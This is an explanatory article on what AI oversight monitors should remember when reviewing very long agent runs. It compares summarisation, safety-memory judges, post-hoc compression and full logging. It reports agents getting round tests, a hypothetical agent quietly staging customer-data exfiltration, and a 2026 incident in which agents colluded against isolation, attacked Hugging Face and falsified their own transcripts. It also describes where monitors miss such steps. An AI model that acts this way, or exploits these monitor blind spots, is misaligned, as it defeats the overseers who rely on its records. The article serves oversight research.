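# What an AI Oversight System Should Remember When Watching Long Agent Trajectories

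## Why a monitor cannot hold a whole agent run in view

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. If told to fix a bug in a program, for example, it might open a file, change a line, run the tests and use the result to choose its next step, continuing until it judges the task done or reaches a limit. A monitor is a second model, or an ordinary program, that reads what the agent has done and scores or flags it for misconduct. Agents now work for hours or days at a stretch, and the record of such a run can be too long for the monitor to read all at once. The monitor therefore has to keep some information from earlier in the run and drop the rest.

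There are four broad approaches to what a monitor should remember. It can keep what looks relevant, keep everything, watch for a list of warning signs written beforehand, or make a brief neutral note of every action.

### How long the records are

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, made up of the instructions, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and their results. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) defines it as a sequence of steps, T = {s₁, s₂, …, s_N}, where each step contains the role, thought, action or observation.

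Humans contribute few of the steps in an agent run. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed a sample of traces from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for June 2026, covering 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls, or about 59 calls a session. Users stepped in only occasionally, and each time they did, the model then worked on its own in a loop, calling tools and reading the results.

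Engineers measure the length of a trajectory in tokens, the units in which language models read and write. A token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 1,000 tokens of English is roughly 750 words. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, which as prose would be about the length of four novels.

A monitor can read only as much at once as fits in its context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Anthropic's recent models hold up to a million tokens, and some older ones hold 200,000. A request fails if its input exceeds the window. The monitor's own instructions and reasoning have to fit in the same space as the transcript. The largest windows can hold a transcript of 500,000 tokens, though accuracy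 falls as they fill, but not one of two million.

Much bigger numbers also circulate, and they measure something else. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, set agents 20 large software tasks with time limits of two to ten hours, and the attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, with the longest reaching 877 million. These totals add up everything the model took in on every call, and an agent normally re-sends its history each time it acts. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 5,000 tokens to the record. The transcript ends at 500,000 tokens, but along the way the model has taken in 5,000 + 10,000 + … + 500,000, which is about 25 million. (A monitor that reread the whole record after every step would run up the same bill.)

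Some projects are too big for any context window. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents running on Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The old version had 535,496 lines. The job took 11 days, with as many as 64 agents working at once, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first full pass at about two days. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, according to figures that Simon Willison (2026) quotes. That output alone would fill a million-token window 690 times.

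Agents run into the limit too. In November 2025 The Decoder reported that an OpenAI coding model had worked on a single assignment for more than 24 hours by using compaction. When the window fills up, the system summarises what seems relevant in the session so far and discards the rest. The main example in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was a 30-hour job that turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. After compaction, a monitor that looks only at the agent's current window will find, in place of the early hours, a summary that a model wrote to get the task finished.

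### How a monitor reads them

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. It also lists what can be examined: the agent's outward actions, its written reasoning, the messages it exchanges with other agents, and its activations (the numbers the network computes internally). A trajectory can contain all of these except the activations.

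A monitor that reads along while the agent works can stop it partway, but has to judge each step without knowing what comes next. If the monitor reads afterwards, it has the complete record, but the damage may already be done. Desai and colleagues had a model help audit every run after it ended, using a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 meant honest engineering, about 0.3 marked the first action that looked like an attempt to cheat the tests, and 0.85 or more meant that the delivered work contained a deliberate way round them. They found attempts to get round the tests or the environment in 13.8% of runs.

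The obvious way to monitor a record that is too long to read at once is to split it into windows. *OwlSight* (2026) presents a monitor that does this for long written reasoning. In training, each window has a budget of 33,024 tokens and repeats the task and the criteria for judging it. Neighbouring windows share about 6,144 tokens of the reasoning, and together the windows cover all of it. A trace of 500,000 tokens would need at least 19 such windows, so the monitor could read every token but never more than about a fifteenth of the trace at once.

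The evaluator in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* grades the quality of agent runs and doesn't look for misconduct. It splits the trajectory more carefully, cutting only where each action stays with its result. It then analyses the batches one at a time and merges the findings at the end. A sliding memory links each batch to the earlier ones, but somebody still has to decide what goes into it.

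### Archive and working memory

"Memory" can mean either an archive or working memory. The archive is everything the system stores and can read later, even if nothing has read it yet. Working memory is the information available to the monitor when it makes a judgement, which for a language model is the contents of its context window. Working memory is much more limited than the archive. Two million tokens of text take up around eight megabytes on a disk, but that is twice as many tokens as the largest Claude models accept.

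Much of the disagreement over what to remember goes away once people specify whether they mean what the system stores or what goes into the prompt. An engineer who wants to keep everything may mean on disk, while a colleague who wants a page of notes may mean in the prompt, and one system can do both. The Bun project worked roughly this way. All of the code and its history sat on disk, but each reviewing model saw only the change under review and none of the reasoning behind it. Sumner arranged this so that the reviewer would look for faults without preconceptions.

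Some of the disagreement remains even with this distinction. The monitor can use an archived step only if something sends it back to that step, and it cannot recover a step that nobody stored.

### Warning intelligence

Governments had a version of this problem long before there were AI agents. Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work that tries to tell a government, early enough to act, that an adversary is preparing something hostile. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, first wrote *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) in the early 1970s as a classified textbook on the subject. The warning analyst continually reviews new developments and judges whether there is a threat that policymakers should know about, and on most days the answer may well be no. Grabo distinguishes this from current intelligence, which reports the latest events, because the warning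 analyst reads today's news against material that goes back weeks or months. The field has never agreed on a definition of warning. For *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) reviewed the literature and consulted practitioners, and found that some official texts define warning by its purpose, which is to avoid surprise, while others define it as a message to a decision-maker. Proctor starts from the view that warning guards a nation against surprise.

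The field also distinguishes indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to confuse. An indicator, in Grabo's usage, is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and analysts usually put it on a list of things to watch for. An indication is something they have actually observed that gives, or seems to give, some insight into what the adversary will do. If "calls up reservists" is on the list, it is an indicator, and a report that a particular country called up its reservists on Monday is an indication. An indication doesn't have to match anything on a list. It can be a photograph, a propaganda broadcast, a fragment of information or the absence of something, and its meaning can be quite unclear. The same terms can be applied to agents. "Creates an account that the task does not call for" is an indicator if somebody wrote it down before the run, and an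 account that the agent actually creates eleven hours in is an indication.

### A migration with five odd steps

Agents doing honest work often take odd steps. About two minutes into the first attempt to convert all of Bun's files, one agent ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another ran the command that brings them back, and then an agent ran a command that wipes uncommitted work. The agents were sharing a copy of the code and accidentally interfering with each other.

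In a hypothetical case, an agent spends two days moving a company's billing system to a new database. Its trajectory runs to 1,500 tool calls and two million tokens. Nearly all of it is routine, but five steps are slightly odd.

| Hour | What the agent did | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Read the settings of a payroll service outside its task | The two systems share some code |
| 11 | Created a second service account | The tests need an account of their own |
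| 19 | Reduced the logging in the invoice module | The log was slowing the tests down |
| 30 | Copied a table of customer records to a temporary folder | The conversion needed a trial on real data |
| 43 | Allowed connections to a new outside address | A supplier of software packages had moved its site |

An engineer who saw any one of these five steps would probably accept the explanation for it. Together, the steps would also fit an agent preparing to send customer records out of the company. The example doesn't include enough information to determine whether the agent is doing this, and a monitor at hour 43 wouldn't have enough either.

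The four answers would leave the monitor with different records. Judged-relevance filtering keeps only what seems important on arrival, which might be the copied customer table and none of the other four. Full logging stores all 1,500 calls unaltered, with the five somewhere among them. A monitor with a list of indicators keeps whichever of the five match an entry, perhaps the new account and the new outside address. A ledger, a short factual record of the agent's actions without a verdict, has a line for every action. The line for hour 19 would be something like "set invoice logging to errors only".

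Which of these is best depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can judge a step's relevance when it happens. Filtering requires this, because at hour 11 the monitor must decide what to do about the new account without knowing what will happen at hours 30 and 43. The second is whether a monitor does better with a few pages or with as much of the two million tokens as its window can hold. The third comes from the history of surprise attacks, and is whether analysts, when warning failed, had lost the information that mattered or had it and explained it away. The migration could go wrong in either way. By hour 43 the monitor may have forgotten the second account, or it may have all five steps in view and accept all five explanations.

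## Keeping what looks relevant

In most of the 1,500 calls in the billing migration, the agent opens files, edits them or runs tests. Very few calls will matter to somebody asking whether the agent behaved honestly, and a reader who has to get through all of them will probably read each one badly. Judged-relevance filtering therefore keeps only what seems important when it arrives.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource in oversight. One supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, so someone must choose which agents get scrutiny. Models have a similar problem, even when the text fits in the context window. Gou's survey of ways to compress model input, *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), points out that long inputs mix key evidence with repetition, background and outdated information,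 and that models are more likely to miss evidence that is scattered or in the middle of the input.

The best argument for filtering is that it can also reveal patterns that are visible only once most of the detail is gone. Suppose a user asks a model to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click looks the same either way. A one-page list of that user's last 300 requests would probably show which it is, but fitting them on one page means leaving out nearly everything about each click.

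### Summarising in two stages

The click farm example comes from Anthropic. In October 2024 the company released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and needed a way to monitor it for misuse. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the resulting system in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* in February 2025.

AI companies usually look for misuse with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular harms and score each interaction. Sumers and colleagues noted that scoring each click separately doesn't show that the clicks together form a click farm, and that a classifier is unlikely to catch a kind of harm it wasn't trained on. They kept the classifiers and added summaries.

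In the first stage, a model reads one interaction, meaning everything that went into Claude and everything that came out. This can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model summarizes it in a few hundred tokens, using a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the types of usage and the harm they might do. It also assigns a harm tier, which determines what human reviewers look at, and cites representative interactions so the reviewers can check the originals.

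The first model therefore selects what to keep based on a single interaction. If it reduces 200,000 tokens to 400, the second model receives only those 400. Only the human reviewers go back to the original interactions.

Anthropic staff checked the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, some from real use and some from internal tests in which colleagues tried to misuse the system. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They found 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough.

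Those are good scores, although a user with 200 interactions would still have about four summaries with a serious gap. A bigger problem is that raters saw only one interaction when they judged whether its summary was "complete", meaning that it captured everything important. If a summary of hour eleven of the migration left out the second service account, a rater could reasonably pass it, because the account had a good explanation and nothing had yet happened to make it look important. So the test shows that the model mostly agrees with people about what looks important at the time, but it can't show whether those people are right.

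The second stage is harder to measure, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge. Their reviewers first read the report on a user. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable. This procedure is good at exposing false alarms but much weaker at finding misses, because users whose reports looked harmless don't seem to have received the same check.

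Anthropic also built the system to catch people misusing Claude. A summary that starts from what the user wanted may have no obvious place for something the agent did on its own, so a monitor for agents would need summaries with different headings.

### A safety memory beside the agent

A monitor that has to approve each action in advance must also choose what to remember as it goes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, first called MAGE and later renamed ShadowMem. The idea comes from the shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses a program uses to return from one routine to another, which helps if an attacker has tampered with the first copy.

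Before every action, ShadowMem does two things. A memory manager takes the existing memory and the latest step, and writes a new memory:

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

Here s_{t−1} is the previous step, made up of the agent's action, its result and any new instruction from the user. A judge then looks at the new memory and at the action the agent wants to take next, a_t. It returns a decision, d_t, and a reason, e_t:

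(d_t, e_t) = J(a_t | m_t)

If the judge rejects the action, the action doesn't run and a human operator gets the reason. The judge has no access to the trajectory itself, so it can't use anything the memory manager leaves out at step 40 when it judges step 41. The manager no longer has that information either, because it works only from its last version of the memory and the newest step.

In return, Wang and colleagues mainly reduce how much text the judge has to read. Because the memory stays short, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. It would grow with the square of that number if the judge reread the whole record at every step.

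They also saw that the manager could become short-sighted. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which here means letting the model try out several memory updates and rewarding those that led to correct decisions. If they had rewarded each update only for the very next decision, the manager would have learned to throw out anything that didn't matter yet. They therefore gave it some credit for later decisions as well:

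R(m_t) = Σ γ^{k−t} · 1[d_k is correct], summed from k = t to the end of the run

The term in brackets is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the credit shrinks. The main test used γ = 0.25, so a decision three steps later has 1/64 the weight of the immediate one, and a decision ten steps later has about a millionth. Training therefore barely rewards the manager for saving something for a dozen steps, let alone for 32 hours.

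Raising γ should fix this, but at 0.99 the share of successful attacks doubled from 8.3% to 16.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, since almost every update then gets credit for almost everything that follows. Tuning γ may not be enough, because even in training, when the right answers are available, it is hard to work out which early note helped with which late decision.

The main test used a set of tasks in which users lead an agent through tool calls that each look harmless but add up to something harmful. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and the monitor on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

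| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | none |
| Trained judge reading the raw record | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Memory and judge, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Memory and judge, both trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The second and last rows provide evidence for filtering, since the same small model made better decisions from a short memory than from the full record while using about half the tokens. The third row shows a risk, since the untrained version stopped every attack by rejecting everything. One plausible reason is that a memory made up of safety concerns makes any agent look dangerous, because it leaves out the hours of ordinary work that would put those concerns in proportion.

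The test is small. Excluding the tasks used for training leaves at most 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks, so 94.4% is 17 out of 18. A second, larger test used malicious instructions planted in material that the agent reads, such as web pages. Averaged over five kinds of attack, 49% to 59% of attacks succeeded against three unprotected agents, and under 1% succeeded against the same agents with ShadowMem. The agents completed nearly as many harmless tasks with ShadowMem as without it.

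Wang and colleagues also varied how heavily they penalised the manager for writing long memories. Doubling the default penalty raised the share of successful attacks from 8.3% to 20.8% and lowered the share of harmless tasks completed to 83.3%. They concluded that the shorter memory had lost important signals. Removing the penalty used more tokens without improving either figure, which suggests that on these tasks, extending memory beyond a certain length doesn't help.

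The memory failed differently when attackers could read both it and the judge's reasons, and had a strong model to refine their attempts. A quarter of these attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues traced this to statements that the memory had stored and that nothing in the trajectory could contradict. In those cases the filter had kept the relevant facts, but the judge accepted an explanation for them.

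These results all come from short runs. The attacks in the main test averaged 3.43 turns and the longest had 24, while the migration has 1,500 calls. Wang and colleagues leave longer runs to future work.

### Choosing after the run is over

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare their system with ShadowMem, under its older name, and object to any memory that a monitor updates as it goes, because "early evidence must be selected before its trajectory-level significance is clear". They describe three ways this can go wrong. The few suspicious steps may be lost among routine ones, the consequences may appear only much later, or steps that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. All three occur to some degree in the migration.

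Hong and colleagues wait until the run has finished. A model called the Compressor then reads the whole trajectory and condenses it into 16 vectors, which are lists of numbers rather than text. Training shapes these vectors to help tell safe runs from unsafe ones. A second model, the Reader, gets the complete trajectory with the 16 vectors added at the end and estimates the probability that the run was unsafe. The compression discards a lot of information, but the Reader still has the original. They chose this over judging from a summary because a summary would drop local details.

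On ASSEBench, a collection of 2,293 annotated agent interactions, the new system built on the model Qwen3-8B was right 91.6% of the time. With the same model, ShadowMem scored 83.1%, and ordinary training without memory scored 80.2%. On R-Judge, where a typical case has only two or three turns, the three were almost level at 93.4%, 92.6% and 92.4% respectively. That fits the idea that compression helps more on longer interactions. But with two older models in the paper's appendix, ordinary training beat the new system on R-Judge by about 7 and 10 percentage points.

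When Hong and colleagues removed the vectors, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop doesn't prove that the compressed evidence is essential, because they had left the Reader almost untrained apart from its last layer, so it had learned to depend on the vectors. With ordinary training, the same model reached 92.4% without them.

They also tested the effect of text length. They took 200 long cases from the LongSafety benchmark, cut them into paragraphs of about 100 words, and had a model rank the paragraphs by relevance to the safety problem. Then they built versions of increasing length, starting with the most relevant paragraphs and appending less relevant ones. From the shortest version to the longest, their own system's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76%, while ShadowMem's fell from about 78% to 55%.

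This result is serious evidence against a memory written on the fly, but the order of the paragraphs limits what it shows. ShadowMem received the most telling material first, when it should have been easy to recognise, and still did worse as padding followed. The test therefore measures how well the memory retains good evidence, but not how well it recognises faint evidence early, which is probably harder. The memory was also limited to 512 tokens, and a larger one might have done better.

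This system comes too late to stop the agent, and it is also hard to audit, as Hong and colleagues admit, because nobody can read the 16 vectors. The Reader avoids losing information only while the whole trajectory fits in its input, which was limited to 32,000 tokens in these experiments. The migration is more than 60 times as long.

Some of the system's mistakes had nothing to do with the trajectory's length. In one case, a user asked an agent to find every patient with Huntington's disease and email their details to a doctor. The agent did so without checking consent or the doctor's role, and the monitor rated the run safe. Hong and colleagues think the run looked too much like an ordinary office task, a search followed by an email. In another case, an agent read a malicious file at the user's request and correctly said what it was, but the monitor rated the run unsafe. A filter that has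 learned what danger usually looks like can both miss harmful behavior and flag safe behavior, however much of the record it keeps.

Extract-and-evaluate also selects afterwards, but it keeps readable text. *Back to Basics* (2026), which credits the scheme to Arike and colleagues, uses it for coding agents whose trajectories are too long for ordinary monitors. One model reads the whole trajectory and extracts the steps that look suspicious, keeping them in order. A second model sees only those steps and gives the final suspicion score.

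In the migration, the extracting model could pick the service account from hour 11 because of what the agent did at hour 43. The evaluating model would then have the odd steps side by side, as someone investigating the run would want. But it would not have the routine work around them, which may show that a step was innocent. The extracting model would also have to read a run this long in pieces. It would not yet have hour 43 when it read the first twelve hours, so the difficulty that Hong and colleagues describe would return.

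*Back to Basics* supplements the monitor with conventional software. One program links steps that involve the same file or other object, to make chains of cause and effect easier to see, and security scanners label known patterns. Such a link could connect hour 11 with hour 30 if the agent used the second account to copy the customer table, but the program won't link the five steps if they have no object in common.

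### What current intelligence leaves out

Governments have long employed people to filter for relevance. The writers of current intelligence, the daily reporting of new developments, have to leave out most of what reaches them. Grabo lists why they omit many possible indications. Some are too tenuous on their own, contradict each other, are no longer current, or don't make a good story. There may also be too many to print. Some, occasionally the most important, are too secret for the publication. In the week after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the usual intelligence publications weren't allowed to mention the discovery.

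Apart from secrecy, these are good editorial reasons for leaving something out, since a reader who wants to know what happened yesterday has little use for a doubtful fragment from six weeks ago. But they also come close to describing early evidence of trouble. Each of the five steps in the migration is weak evidence on its own. By hour 43 the payroll settings are forty hours old, and an agent turning down the logging because the tests are slow is not newsworthy. A model asked to report "the important events of the last hour" will probably make much the same cuts as the writer of a daily bulletin.

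According to Grabo, a night duty officer who relies on such reporting may know the latest news better than anyone and still never have seen the items from earlier months that explain it. Analysts can also misread a lack of news. The last days before a surprise attack sometimes bring fewer new signs than the weeks before them, so the daily publication has little to report, and its readers and even its writers may come to believe that the danger has eased when it is as great as ever. In the migration, the agent does nothing odd between hour 30 and hour 43. A monitor that relied on its most recent hourly summaries would find twelve reassuring ones in a row just before the agent opened a connection to an outside address.

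She wanted separate warning specialists who had no daily deadline and could study possible indications in depth. Pieces of information that looked unreliable or even ridiculous when they came in can matter a great deal months later, she writes, "provided the analyst has saved them" and can fit them into the current picture. Following this advice means saving some information before the analyst can justify keeping it.

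### When a dropped detail turns out to matter

Grabo's proviso is the main objection to filtering by judged relevance. If the filter drops a detail early, nobody can weigh it later, and several slightly suspicious steps can add up to strong evidence only if they are all available at once. According to Gou, compressing too much breaks chains of evidence, while keeping too much adds delay and noise.

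How bad the loss is depends on whether the original stays in the archive and whether anything prompts the judge to reread it. The four designs differ a good deal in this respect.

| Design | What the final judge sees | When the selection happens | Way back to a dropped detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical summarization | Summaries of up to hundreds of interactions | After each interaction | A human reviewer can open the original |
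| ShadowMem | A short memory and the next action | Before every action | None |
| Compressor and Reader | 16 vectors and the whole record | After the run | The record is already in view |
| Extract-and-evaluate | The extracted steps | After the run | None for the evaluating model |

Sumers and colleagues partly addressed this objection. They gave their summarising model a description of known harms, but also told it to flag plainly harmful usage that the description didn't cover. This worked at least once in practice, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. The instruction is easy to add to any monitor, but it only lengthens the list of things that count as dangerous. It gives the model a reason to mention explosive ingredients, but not a second service account, which doesn't look dangerous. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) avoids the problem by having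 a model write down the facts of a run without seeing the policy that somebody will later check them against.

Another reply is to keep links to the source. Anthropic's usage reports link to the interactions that the second model chose to cite. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and keeps every piece of evidence with its original content, an identifier and its location in the record. A program that uses no language model then groups the evidence into requests, actions and responses, and sorts these by task.

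Sun and colleagues tried this on about 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent decided. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision. The average score across eight models rose from 0.42 with the raw record to 0.47 with the organised version, and seven of the eight improved. The gain is modest, and the test covered questionable decisions by honest agents. It does show that a monitor can have a more orderly view of a run and keep its links to the original text. But the system keeps the evidence and arranges it better, so it is hardly a filter. A real filter can lose the links along with the material it drops, because if the summary of hour 11 doesn't mention the account, it has no citation for the account either.

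The most practical response is to reread when something looks suspicious, as Anthropic's reviewers did. A model could do the same by sorting the steps quickly, then reading the doubtful ones in full before giving a verdict. This makes a filter's mistakes much less serious, because it might need to keep only two of the migration's five odd steps instead of all of them. If the monitor still has the copied customer table in its notes when the agent allows connections to a new outside address, it has a reason to search the archive for anything to do with accounts, logging or customer data. That search would turn up at least two of the other steps.

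The monitor still has to become suspicious from what the filter kept. If the notes contain only the customer table and a sensible explanation for copying it, the monitor has no particular reason to look further. Random checks help a little. Anthropic's reviewers read some interactions that the report hadn't cited, though only for users whose reports already looked bad. A monitor that opened a random 1% of the migration's calls would read 15 of them, with roughly a 5% chance of finding at least one of the five odd steps. If it did, it would most likely find only one, with a good explanation.

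## Keeping everything

Full logging lets people decide later which parts of the trajectory matter. If customer records from the billing migration turn up for sale six months after the job, an investigator can go back to hour 11 in the log and see how the agent set up the second account and what permissions it gave the account. If a filter had dropped those steps, the investigator might never learn that the account existed.

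The main argument for full logging is that people don't know in advance what they will need to learn from the logs. During a database migration, for example, a company wants to know whether the new database works. If customer data later leaks, it wants to know which accounts could read the customer table. A filter designed for the first question may discard the records needed to answer the second.

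Grabo came to much the same view from working with government files. She advised saving items that look ridiculous on arrival, and wrote that in doubtful cases "it is better to retain more rather than less". Analysts needed the original item, or a competent summary if it was very long, with its source and date. They could do without the daily summaries and most of the situation reports, which is roughly the reverse of what an agent keeps after compaction. Old files could also suddenly become useful again. For ten years hardly anyone asked for the studies of the Soviet reaction to the 1956 Hungarian revolt. Interest picked up in the summer of 1968, when Soviet forces were preparing to invade Czechoslovakia.

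She didn't want analysts to keep literally everything. In the same passage she tells them to throw out current information that will interest nobody next week, and she thought a good chronology of a crisis made most of the paper behind it unnecessary. One of her reasons was to save file space, which matters much less now. She also observed that an analyst who keeps subject files does much of the research while filing, whereas one who relies on a library has to recover each item separately and start from scratch. This still applies to a full log, which resembles the library because storing it does none of the research.

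### The mail logs that exposed an intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is mostly about Microsoft's security failures, but it also shows unusually clearly what organisations could and couldn't find out with the logs they had.

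The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that the mail service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Microsoft didn't notice the intrusion, but the US State Department did, because it had paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff had used this log to list every application that accessed the department's mail, and had written rules that raised an alert when an application departed from its usual pattern. On 16 June one of these rules, which they called Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts. The activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

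Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logging. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the detailed log, but it couldn't provide earlier entries because it had never collected them. Microsoft first reported that Commerce's data was stolen on 21 June, but partial audit logs it provided later showed that the intruders had had access since 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, again because the victims lacked the detailed logs.

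Which key had signed a token would have seemed a dull technical detail in May, but by the end of June it was among the most reliable ways of finding the intruders. Microsoft had by then identified the stolen key and revoked it. Its own systems were no longer signing anything with that key, so any further use of it had to be the intruders' work.

Gaps in the record left other questions open. The first known access was on 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft had worked out the date from logs it normally kept for 30 days. Nobody knows how the intruders got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and was still investigating them nine months later. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, in which the key leaked through a file that a crashing system left behind. Microsoft publicly corrected this six months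 later, acknowledging that it had found no such file containing the key and had no logs that showed the key leaving.

The Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging by default and at no extra charge. Microsoft promised "even more robust sensors and logs" (Fortune, 2024). But the Board also heard that few organisations analysed the large mail-access log in detail, and it thought that buying the log would not have been enough. The State Department also had three years of experience with odd mailbox access, and its staff followed up an alert that might well have been another false alarm.

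The case is strong evidence for keeping more than seems necessary, but weaker evidence for keeping everything, since the State Department needed one well-designed log of one kind of event, a kind that somebody at Microsoft had decided in advance was worth recording.

### Reconstructing a week of agent activity

The closest thing to a test of full logging for AI agents came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the report, two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

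The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It contained 1.2 million entries, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files after the investigators reassembled the fragmented files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run. Many of these were several million tokens long.

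METR established from these records that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Judging by their reasoning, the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation was scored. With only a log of actions, investigators could hardly have distinguished this from an attempt to steal the answers. METR also searched for agents that had thought of warning a human, and found between three and six that briefly considered it but none that warned anyone. Without the reasoning, investigators could not have known that any agent had considered it.

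On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. METR sampled messages from the board, tried to find the agents that had written them, and concluded that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the agents in those transcripts had written about 30% of the messages. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search for any agent that had used the board during the incident. This enlarged the set to 1,300 transcripts, and the agents in it accounted for well over 95% of the messages.

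This is the best evidence for full logging in either case. OpenAI first selected transcripts after the attack, when it already knew a good deal about it, and still missed most of the activity. A filter running in early July would have had much less information. Because OpenAI still had the other transcripts, the poor selection only delayed the investigation by about two weeks. If it had stored only the transcripts that matched the first search, nobody could have corrected the mistake or perhaps even discovered it.

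Keeping the records also let METR search them again as it learned what to look for. It ran twelve searches over the full set, each for a different kind of behaviour. An early search for deception had missed that some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. After finding examples, METR wrote a new search for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total.

OpenAI did something similar with older material. According to its technical report on the incident, researchers went back to the stored reasoning from a training run and measured how often the agents had communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed fairly constant during training, but more serious cases, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. The researchers only thought to measure this because of the incident. OpenAI's timeline of events goes back to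 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the server that later hosted the message board. That was almost twelve weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a single stray file would not have seemed significant at the time.

Even this record was incomplete. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, and some broke off early. METR checked the transcripts by choosing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93, identified only the agent for six, and couldn't trace the last one. From this it estimated that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. It could make this estimate only because it had two separate records to compare, since a single log doesn't show what is missing from it.

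The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, although a timestamp takes only a few bytes to store. Without them, it is hard to tell who influenced whom among a thousand agents. METR rebuilt the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the rest from those. When METR tested the method on times it already knew, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

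METR saw no board messages from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a new server. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage the day before the move, so the earlier messages may still exist in an archive that METR didn't examine.

None of this stopped the attack. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, a week after it had ended. It has since introduced monitoring in which a model reads agents' reasoning as they work, and it believes this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the agents were producing enough evidence to raise an alarm, but no monitor was reading it.

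### What a complete log contains

"Everything" needs a definition, because each field a log omits makes some later question impossible to answer. For the billing migration, a complete log would contain at least the following.

| Field | What it holds | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The exact command, with every option | Which permissions the agent gave the second account |
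| Full outputs | Everything the tool returned, including errors | Whether the tests really needed an account of their own |
| File contents | Each file before and after a change | Which customer records went into the temporary folder |
| Identity | The agent, model version and account behind each action | Whether the second account made that copy |
| Timestamps | When each call began and ended | Whether the tests were slow before the agent reduced the logging |
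| Visible reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | What reason the agent had for allowing the new address |

Teams that want to save space usually shorten the outputs first because they are long and dull, but several of the innocent explanations in the migration depend on them. If the log records that the agent ran the tests but not how long they took, an investigator has to take the agent's word that logging was slowing them down.

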